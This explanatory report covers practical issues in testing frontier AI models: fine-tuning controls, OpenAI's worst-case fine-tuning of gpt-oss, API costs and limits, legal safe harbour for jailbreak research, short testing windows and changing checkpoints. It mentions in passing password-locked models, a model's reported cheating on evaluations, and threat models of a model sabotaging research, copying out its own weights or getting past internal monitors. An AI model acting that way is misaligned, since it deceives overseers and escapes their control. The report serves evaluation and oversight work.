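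The other 12 points seem to come from what the model learned from the solutions, because the weaker model gained 11 points from the same solutions and the closed model gained only 2 on topics they didn't cover. With 500 questions, each score could be off by about four points either way, so the 2-point gain may be chance. The tester could report that the model was capable of roughly 52% before training on the solutions and reached 64% on cell culture afterward.

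These controls can give misleading results. If the weaker model is too weak to learn from the file, its lack of progress doesn't show that the stronger model learned nothing from it. Training on recipes might teach a general habit of checking each step, and a tester could then mistake some newly taught ability for one the model already had. Even bad examples can raise a score. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on the weak model's answers, correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than what the locked models already produced, so the training had probably weakened the lock.

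The 52% matters most for judging the model as sold, without fine-tuning. If attackers can fine-tune it and get similar solutions, the 64% is more relevant, even though the solutions account for part of it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced that second situation in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune them without screening, so testing only the released version would not have shown what attackers could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity.

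They imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. Their access went far beyond what a fine-tuning customer gets:

| | Customer using OpenAI's service | OpenAI's test of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An older model from a short list | A near-final checkpoint of the model it was about to release |
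| Method | One of a few standard methods | OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system, with a web browser or computer terminal |
| Examples | Must pass screening | Specialist biology and hacking tasks |
| Finished model | Must pass safety checks | No refusals, by design |

OpenAI made one version of the model with only its refusals removed and others with extra training in each field. Comparing them separates the effect of removing refusals from the effect of added skill, much as the format-only control does.

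The released model scored about 0% on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, because it always refused. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to web browsing. The model fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

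The cybersecurity training had much less effect. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 hacking puzzles raised the score on professional-level puzzles slightly, within the margin of error. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools. Repeated attempts would help, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that reaching a 75% success rate on the professional set would take 367 tries per puzzle.

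OpenAI compared the biology version with a helpful-only version of its o3 model, which it had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests run with SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either field.

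The comparison with other open-weight models is less even because OpenAI didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1 or the other rivals. It therefore underestimated their worst case and probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous beside them than it was. This somewhat strengthens the claim that gpt-oss added little to existing risks. The estimate of gpt-oss's own risk could still be too low, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and OpenAI didn't try restoring the hazardous biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data.

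### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the experiments before the release. METR read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, then questioned OpenAI's researchers. It assessed whether the method was likely to bring out the model's full capabilities, but not the model's overall capabilities or the decision to release it. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR (2025) published its account of the review in October.

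METR made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as urgent. One was to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability, and OpenAI responded with results for the model version that had only its refusals removed. Others concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory protocols. It was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI added training data aimed at ProtocolQA and reran all the models on a corrected version of the test, because the earlier version had overestimated their performance.

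OpenAI said it had adopted 9 of the 17 recommendations, while METR's table adds up to 8. The difference may be the recommendation to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High, which METR counted as only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. Outsiders could therefore examine how hard OpenAI had tried to raise the model's scores, but they couldn't check how close those scores came to the level OpenAI would have considered too dangerous.

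## Rate limits, cost and terms of service for ordinary accounts

OpenAI used its own training system and staff for its gpt-oss experiments. A tester with an ordinary account pays for every request, can send a limited number of tokens per minute and must follow the standard terms of service. The cost and rate limit determine how small a difference between models the tester can detect, and the terms restrict which subjects they can safely ask about.

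### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose one model completes an agent task in 30% of runs and another in 50%. If a tester runs each model ten times, the weaker model will do at least as well as the stronger one about a quarter of the time.

To choose a better number of runs, testers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of runs per model is then roughly:

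*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for 5% and 80%. For rates of 30% and 50%, the formula gives 91 runs.

The cost of a run depends on how many tokens it uses. Agents use many input tokens because the software around the model sends the whole conversation again at each step. This estimate assumes 3 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens per run. The Next Web's *Anthropic's cheaper Opus arrives weeks before its IPO* (September 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5's list price as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, so a run costs $12 + $4 = $16. The last column of the table assumes the tester can process 400,000 tokens a minute.

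| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per model | Cost per model | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 50% | 91 | about $1,460 | 12 hours |
| 40% and 50% | 385 | about $6,160 | 51 hours |
| 45% and 50% | 1,562 | about $25,000 | almost 9 days |

Detecting a difference half as large would cost roughly four times as much. These figures are for only one task, and comparing the models separately on each of 20 such tasks, with 91 runs per task, would cost about $29,000 per model. A tester who only wants an average across tasks would do better to run many tasks a few times each than one task 91 times.

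Safeguards add to the cost of testing. If filters stop a third of the runs, the tester has to start about 137 to finish 91, and the finished runs may not be typical of the ones that were stopped.

Prices vary between models. In September 2026, OpenAI's API page *GPT-6 Astra* listed prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same 91 runs would cost $3,640, or $40 each. But much of an agent's input is text it has already sent, and OpenAI charges only $1 per million tokens for input it has stored from an earlier request. If 80% of the input came from this store and the tester paid $12.50 per million tokens to add the rest to it, a run would cost about $20. OpenAI also halves its prices for customers who submit requests in batches and wait for the results. This suits a test made of separate questions, but not an agent that needs the result of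 each command before it can choose the next.

### What the published limits allow

Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes limits on speed and monthly spending that rise across three standard tiers. The last two columns below apply the November 2026 limits to the $16 runs in the example.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Opus 5.5 input tokens per minute | Runs per month | Calendar months needed for 91 runs |
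|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 2 million | 31 | 3 |
| Build | $1,000 | 5 million | 62 | 2 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 10 million | 12,500 | 1 |

At the Start tier, the speed limit alone would let a tester send the input for all 91 runs in under two and a half hours. The main obstacle is the spending cap, which covers only 31 runs a month. With 31 runs of each model, a tester would detect the difference between 30% and 50% only a little over a third of the time. Customers can ask for a higher limit, but new ones may begin in a separate Evaluation tier with lower limits, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

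OpenAI's limits also depended mostly on how much a customer had paid. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, in September 2026 a customer in the lowest paid tier could spend $100 a month, enough for two of the Astra runs described above. A customer who had paid $1,000 in total qualified for the top tier and could spend $200,000 a month. By late November, OpenAI had replaced these tiers with three called Build, Launch and Grow, which still depend on how much credit a customer has bought. *OpenAI API rate limits*, a guide by the software vendor Respan, put the Build limit at 1 million tokens a minute for flagship models, rising to 40 million after $500 of purchases.

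Such limits can change quickly. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit for its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, as Willison (2025) noted in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*. The 91 runs in the example would have taken almost a week at the old limit and under ten hours at the new one.

A few details of these systems can distort a test if the tester overlooks them:

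- Anthropic returns the same error code for reaching the monthly cap as for sending requests too fast. Waiting a minute fixes the second problem, but after reaching the cap, every retry fails until the next month or until Anthropic raises the limit. A script that scores errors as wrong answers would fail the model on every remaining task.
- OpenAI can reject requests from a customer who is within the limits but has increased traffic too quickly. Failed requests also count towards the limit.
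- OpenAI counts the maximum output length that a customer sets, if this is larger than its estimate of the request's size. Setting a high maximum, so that a reasoning model has room to finish, can therefore use up the allowance even when the answers are short. Anthropic counts only the output that the model produces.
- Both companies apply limits to the whole organisation, so a research group may have to share its allowance with everyone else on its university's account.

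Paying more doesn't necessarily give a customer access to every model. OpenAI warns that some models have their own access requirements, so a customer who has reached the right tier may still be unable to use them.

### How the budget changed a result in mathematics

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) shows how much a result can depend on what the tester spends. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI models, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for importance and difficulty. The models had to write each proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs.

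GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved two problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With a limit of $200, both of Astra's successful attempts would have run out of money, and all five models would have scored zero. (The agent could see how much money it had left, so it might have worked differently with less.)

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and variations in the agent's setup. Across all attempts, it solved five problems:

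| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every success on the last three problems cost more than the original $300 limit. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Successful attempts account for less than $5,500 of the total, so almost all the money went on failed attempts. A developer that announced only the five solutions and their costs would make this kind of work look far cheaper than it is.

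Epoch AI still gives Astra's score as 2 out of 68, because the extra attempts didn't follow the benchmark's rules. That is the right figure to compare with the other models, which had no extra attempts. But the comparison is statistically weak, because if two equally good models solved two problems between them, one of them would solve both about half the time. The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra's two successes weren't luck, since it solved problems 74 and 126 every time.

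A limit in dollars also makes the score depend on prices. At the list prices above, $300 buys two and a half times as many tokens from Opus 5.5 as from Astra. If OpenAI cut Astra's prices by 20%, the $363 solution to problem 548 would cost about $290, and the same attempt would fit within the limit. The benchmark therefore measures what a model can do for a set amount of money, which is useful to a buyer. Someone worried about a well-funded attacker would learn more from the larger budgets.

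Even spending $220,000 did not reveal the limit of what AI could do. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. This count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that such announcements are hard to interpret. The successes are "a numerator without a denominator" because companies often don't disclose how many problems they tried or what they spent.

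Extra attempts can matter on a smaller scale too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes an earlier benchmark. GPT-5 Pro had no API at first, so Epoch AI typed the problems into the web app and marked the answers by hand. The model solved 6 of 48 problems. When the API became available, the model again solved six, but not the same six, and the two runs together solved eight. Reporting only the combined result would have raised the score from 13% to 17%.

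### Free tokens and the people who grant them

OpenAI had also paid for that earlier benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's problems, and can see the problems and solutions except for a set that Epoch AI holds back. Epoch AI may publish results for any company's model, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. Epoch AI can use the held-back set to check whether an OpenAI model does better on problems the company has seen. Other researchers can't check the rest of the questions.

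More often, developers support outside testing by giving away tokens. METR, whose policy on this is unusually explicit, accepts no funding from AI companies and no payment for assessing the risks of their models, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. Its money comes from foundations, individuals and other donors, including AISI, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. METR reported on its *Updates* page on 14 August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

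Free tokens can still create a conflict of interest, because a tester may hesitate to offend the company that supplies them. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Beth Barnes of METR gave free model access as an example of the organization's conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was also open to donations from some employees of AI companies, as long as these donations made up less than half its funding. It now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

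With $71 million, METR could probably pay for most of its own tokens. The whole Erdős exercise cost about 0.3% of that. But METR can't buy access to a model before release or to raw reasoning, so it depends on developers more for access than for money. It still reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but this dependence does affect which models it can examine closely. Of the 22 assessments on its front page, METR marks only three as having no company involvement, and all three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights are public.

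A university group with a small grant may be unable to run a test without free tokens. Some developers run researcher-access programmes that authorise selected research. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that these programmes were too small and poorly funded to replace independent access. They wrote that the company usually chose the participants, and that applicants without connections to its staff might never get an answer. They based this partly on informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it is better evidence that researchers perceived favouritism than of how often it happened. But a company that chooses its own critics has a reason to prefer friendly ones, and readers can't see which proposals it turned down.

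### What the terms of service forbid

A developer's terms of service make the prohibitions in its usage policy binding. If a customer breaks them, the developer can close the account or take legal action. These policies generally prohibit requests designed to produce harmful output, which a tester who studies safeguards has to send. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues wrote in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that companies' policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security. An ordinary customer does not have permission to do this, though a tester who has signed an agreement with the developer may.

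Longpre and colleagues reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can disrupt more than one experiment, because a researcher's other projects may depend on the same account. Longpre and colleagues also reported that some researchers therefore chose milder attacks, waited to see what happened to others, or shared their findings only with close contacts. As a result, published tests from ordinary accounts may cover harmless subjects better than the most important ones.

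The threat of suspension also makes it harder to collect a full sample. If each run on a hazardous subject carried a 1% chance of suspension, a tester would have only a 40% chance of finishing 91 runs. Even without a suspension, early requests may affect the results of later ones, because GPT-6 Astra can refuse more requests from users flagged as high risk. The runs would then not be independent, although the sample-size formula assumes they are. A tester could check for this by sending the requests in random order and seeing whether refusals became more common as the test went on.

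Legal action seems much less likely than suspension, but some researchers fear it. Klyman and colleagues point to the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and to part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts getting around technical protections. The US Department of Justice has said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't clearly cover someone who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous biological advice, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. Klyman and colleagues also note that OpenAI described the New York Times's research on ChatGPT as hacking when it tried to have the newspaper's lawsuit dismissed. This is weak evidence that OpenAI would sue a safety researcher, because it was defending itself.

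Developers have since begun to lift some of the restrictions for some customers. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, Daybreak (also called Trusted Access for Cyber), requires approval, and a further level, Daybreak Red, requires separate approval. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it would use Daybreak to roll out less restrictive cyber safeguards.

A report based on this access has to name the programme and access level, because the results may show more capability than the public can get from the model but less than the model has. OpenAI also decides who gets access, so the concern about companies choosing their own critics applies here too.

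### The safe-harbour proposal

In computer security, many companies promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow agreed rules. This promise is called a safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two such promises:

- **A legal safe harbour** would protect researchers from lawsuits if they follow the company's rules for reporting flaws.
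- **A technical safe harbour** would protect them from account suspension and similar measures. Companies could let universities or non-profit organisations decide which researchers qualify, or at least explain suspensions and offer a fair appeal.

They compared seven companies' policies, using one product or model family from each: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 2, Cohere's Command, Inflection's Inflection-1 and Midjourney's image generator. They looked at how researchers could get access, which kinds of research each company protected, and whether it explained its decisions and allowed appeals. None offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI, Google and Meta protected research on traditional security flaws, such as ways into other people's accounts, but Meta kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gives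 little reassurance to someone about to publish an embarrassing result.

By February 2025, three companies offered some protection beyond traditional security, according to Klyman and colleagues:

| Company | What it offered | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A safe harbour extended to "model issues research" and, in limited cases, academic research on model safety | A clear definition of what it covered |
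| Anthropic | Rewards for new jailbreaks that work across many requests in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity | Protection for research outside the reward programme |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and adversarial attacks, if researchers report flaws properly | An explicit legal promise |

OpenAI made its change in response to an early draft of the paper. Anthropic started its programme after the paper came out, though it may have had other reasons. A reward programme is narrower than a safe harbour because the company decides which flaws it wants to hear about. For example, someone who measures how often a model gives bad medical advice may find something important that isn't a jailbreak.

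Support for a safe harbour has grown more than the protections themselves. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting one in March 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also argued for one, on the grounds that it would help build evidence about AI risks. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking for both kinds of protection. They pointed out that developers could grant most of this protection without waiting for a law, by publishing clear permission to test, a way to report flaws and a promise not to retaliate.

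The main objection is that people with bad intentions would claim to be researchers. This isn't a serious problem for the legal promise, because a court or the company can decide afterwards whether someone followed the rules, and anyone who broke the law would lose the protection. It is more serious for the technical promise, because if a company leaves an account open and its owner gets real help with a weapon, a later investigation can't undo that. Klyman and colleagues accept that companies may have to review some researchers in advance, with help from independent reviewers. This would exclude some legitimate testers, but fewer than automatic suspension with no way to appeal.

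A safe harbour would also leave the model's safeguards in place. A protected researcher could send thousands of hazardous requests without losing their account. This would let them measure how often the safeguards fail, but not what the model can do without them.

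## Which version is tested, and for how long

A customer with a low spending cap can spread a test over several months. A tester with pre-release access usually has to finish before launch, while the developer may still be changing the model. Two reports on models with the same name can therefore describe different checkpoints, tested for very different lengths of time.

### Disclosed test windows

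miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the durations that developers and testers had disclosed up to GPT-5.5, mostly as quotations from system cards and METR's reports. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and checked only some of it, so there may be errors. Three entries match other accounts. SecureBio gives the same dates for GPT-5.5, METR gives the same two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Charnock and colleagues also report less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The last row comes from METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 test.

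| Model and launch | Tester | Time | Version or other detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Testing ended 3 days before launch |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint arrived 4 weeks before launch |
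| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | AISI had an early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Two checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week | Apollo Research also received two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints |
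| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | Not stated |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days are three weeks. None of the windows is clearly as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. But the table covers only tests with a published duration, and METR, for example, published none for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other testers may have had more or less time.

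Sometimes an evaluator gets no time to test a model before release. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the decision caused concern in the UK government and at AISI.

The usable time can be much shorter than the window. METR published a log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

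- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **7 November:** It received a second checkpoint.
- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR to treat the second checkpoint as final.
- **12 November:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint's results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected all its published results after the bug warning, except where it says it used the early checkpoint. That left METR two days before the preliminary report and a week before publication on 19 November. The first week was still useful because METR could use the early checkpoint to prepare its software and look for faulty tasks.

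### What a short window rules out

With three weeks or less, testers rely mainly on tools and tasks they already have. Charnock and colleagues write that testers usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build custom software around the model or rerun failed tests in that time. A short test can find obvious dangers, but a reassuring result is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time to develop. Giving no assessment was more informative than running old tests and reporting no findings.

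Debugging the tests takes time too. When METR reviewed failed runs of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's early checkpoint, it found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Leaving them out raised the final model's estimated time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The change didn't affect METR's conclusion, and it raised GPT-5's estimate by about as much. But METR had looked only at failures, so the correction could only raise the estimate. A fuller check would also have looked for tasks that were too easy to pass. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex agent software, but couldn't complete a like-for-like comparison with its own standard setup during the assessment.

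Long tasks are especially hard to rerun. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run in AISI's Zero Energy simulation took 42.6 hours. A tester with a six-day window (144 hours) could fit in three batches of runs that long, one after another. More computers would allow more runs in each batch, but not a fourth batch. If the first two batches each expose a new bug in the simulation, the tester has only one batch left to get a clean result.

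Longer testing windows require more work from the developer's staff and may delay a launch. They also make it more likely that the developer will change the model before releasing it, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. Starting a month early may let a tester do better work, but on a checkpoint that is less like the released model.

### When the released model is a different checkpoint

AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much the checkpoint can matter. AISI used two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack. The Last Ones imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Cooling Tower focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment.

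According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, the model was the first to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. It got stuck on Cooling Tower in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

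The runs on The Last Ones don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better, although it succeeded six times and the older one three times. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the checkpoint made no difference. The 9 successes could fall among the 20 runs in 167,960 ways. In 31,060 of these, or 18.5%, the older checkpoint gets three successes or fewer. A gap at least this large in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided *p*-value is about 0.37.

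| Range | Older checkpoint | Newer checkpoint | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Cooling Tower | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Both, in one stratified exact test | 3 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.07 |

The table assumes ten attempts by the older checkpoint on Cooling Tower, which is consistent with Epoch AI's account of the results. Together, the results from the two ranges suggest a difference between the checkpoints, but it isn't significant at the usual 0.05 level. They don't show that the checkpoints were equal either, since reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 60% would take about 40 runs of each. Counting the steps completed would be a more sensitive measure than recording only whether a run was completed, because it would distinguish a run that stops at step 31 from one that stops at step 5.

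Other tests provide better evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. On this index, the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April was much stronger. That later version was an estimated 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The index isn't fully independent of the results above because it includes AISI's ranges, but several other benchmarks also showed large gains, which suggests the improvement was probably real.

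AISI's first report therefore understated the capabilities of the model that Anthropic's partners already had. It also complicated comparisons with GPT-5.5, which some people argued was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's model. That was a fair reading of the early checkpoint's results but not of the released version's.

GPT-5.5 also has two results on The Last Ones. In its launch safety report, OpenAI gave AISI's result as 1 success in 10 attempts, while AISI reported 3 in 10 in May. Neither account explains the difference. Chance could easily account for it (Fisher's test, *p* = 0.58), but AISI may also have used a different checkpoint or setup. OpenAI says AISI had a "representative launch checkpoint", along with one that refused fewer cyber requests. "Representative" could mean the exact weights that customers later received or something similar.

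A tester can reduce this uncertainty by running a small, fixed set of tasks on every checkpoint, including the released model. If the scores match, the full results from the earlier checkpoint are more likely to apply to the released model. The developer can also say exactly which checkpoint it provided and what changed afterwards.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead estimated how capable later models might become. It projected OpenAI's past progress forward, took the high end of the range, and assumed that OpenAI might have had a similarly capable model internally 60 days before the release. The resulting worst case for April 2026 was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, which METR judged too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, two months after that date, was 11.3 hours. This fits the projection but is only weak evidence for it, because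 the range for Sol reaches 40 hours. Such a forecast can account for small changes between checkpoints, but not for a sudden breakthrough.

### Changes after release

A model can also change after release while keeping its name. OpenAI issued new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, with a new capabilities assessment. METR's and SecureBio's June results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from tests of the earlier version, which a reader who knows only the model's name could easily miss.

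*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of such changes, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, no better than guessing, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as returned fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version had added formatting marks that stopped the code from running and that a programmer could have removed in seconds. The study is good evidence that a model update can break a test or a customer's software, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable.

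Those two versions had separate dated names in OpenAI's API. Where a developer offers dated versions, a tester should use one and record its name, because a general name such as "gpt-4" can later point to a different model. Even under a dated name, the developer may keep the weights fixed but change the filters, the system prompt or the rule for sending requests to a fallback model.

Different hosts can also serve an open-weight model differently. A host might compress the weights to save money, for instance, which can change the answers. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treated this as a statistical question: do two sets of answers come from the same distribution? Their method compares how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference model, *y* and *y*′ are answers from the endpoint, and *k* measures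 the similarity of two texts, the statistic is:

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero when answers from different sets resemble each other as much as answers from the same set do. To judge whether a larger value could be due to chance, a tester can pool the answers, split them at random many times and count how often the random sets differ by at least as much.

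With an average of 10 answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% across the changes they tried, so it would miss a typical change about 23% of the time. In summer 2024, they applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 endpoints had been faithful, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced only one or two such results by chance.

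This is harder to do with a closed model because there are no public weights to compare with. A tester would have to save reference answers during the original test and repeat the same prompts later. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a weekly test would wrongly indicate a change two or three times a year. A match also covers only the prompts used, so answers to questions about history could stay the same while the developer tightened a filter on virology.

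Eventually the developer retires the model, and outsiders can no longer repeat the test. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need stable access even after a newer version replaces the one they tested, so that outsiders can replicate results and check whether a developer published only its best runs.

### Testing before or after release

A test can influence the decision to release a model only if it finishes early enough for the developer to act on the results. METR sent OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. Six days might be enough time to adjust a filter or postpone the launch, but probably not to retrain the model. AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, so any serious finding would have come when Anthropic's plans were almost complete.

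Testing after release lets testers examine the product people use. In the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI had switched off its biological filters, so SecureBio could draw no clear conclusion about how reliably the deployed product would refuse dangerous questions. Only a later test with the filters on could answer that. Testers can also take longer after release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its GPT-4o evaluation to 7 August 2024, 86 days after the launch. METR lists the evaluation as a partnership with the developer, so partnerships don't always produce results before release.

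The strongest approach is to run the same core tasks before release and again on the public version. If a model becomes more dangerous between the two tests, the developer can still restrict access but can't undo harm already done. If the weights are open, the developer can't recall the copies either, so testing after release is a much poorer substitute for testing before it.

A staged release can combine some of the advantages of testing before and after release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted organisations. Testing during this stage can inform the decision to widen access. However, the term "pre-release" then becomes ambiguous, because a test can take place before the public has access but after the first customers have started using the model.

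### Risks before any release

METR argued in January 2025 that even a good test before public release may come too late. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, it compared such testing to crash tests for cars. That approach works when the main danger comes from customers using the product, but a powerful AI model can also cause harm while its developer is training it or using it internally. METR described three ways this could happen:

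- Someone could steal the weights and use the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Employees could misuse the model in secret.
- The model could pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

Theft is the hardest of these to reverse. A developer can close a public API or stop using a model internally, but as long as the weights exist, someone might steal them. A test just before launch does little about the risk of theft in the months before it.

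METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, forecast the abilities of future models and avoid training models they couldn't handle safely. It also recommended stronger security, monitoring of internal use, more openness about unreleased models and better protection for whistleblowers. It still considered testing before public release useful against misuse by customers. It called such testing "likely a necessary measure", but not enough on its own.

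Developers have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra through an alignment evaluation that could block its internal use, encrypted its checkpoints and monitored its complete work records. METR has also tested companies' internal controls. In March 2026, it reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, the assignment was to imagine being an evil Claude that wanted to launch a rogue copy of itself inside the company. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found new weaknesses. These results support METR's case that internal systems need outside scrutiny, but they show only that a skilled person could find gaps and don't measure how likely a model would be to use them.

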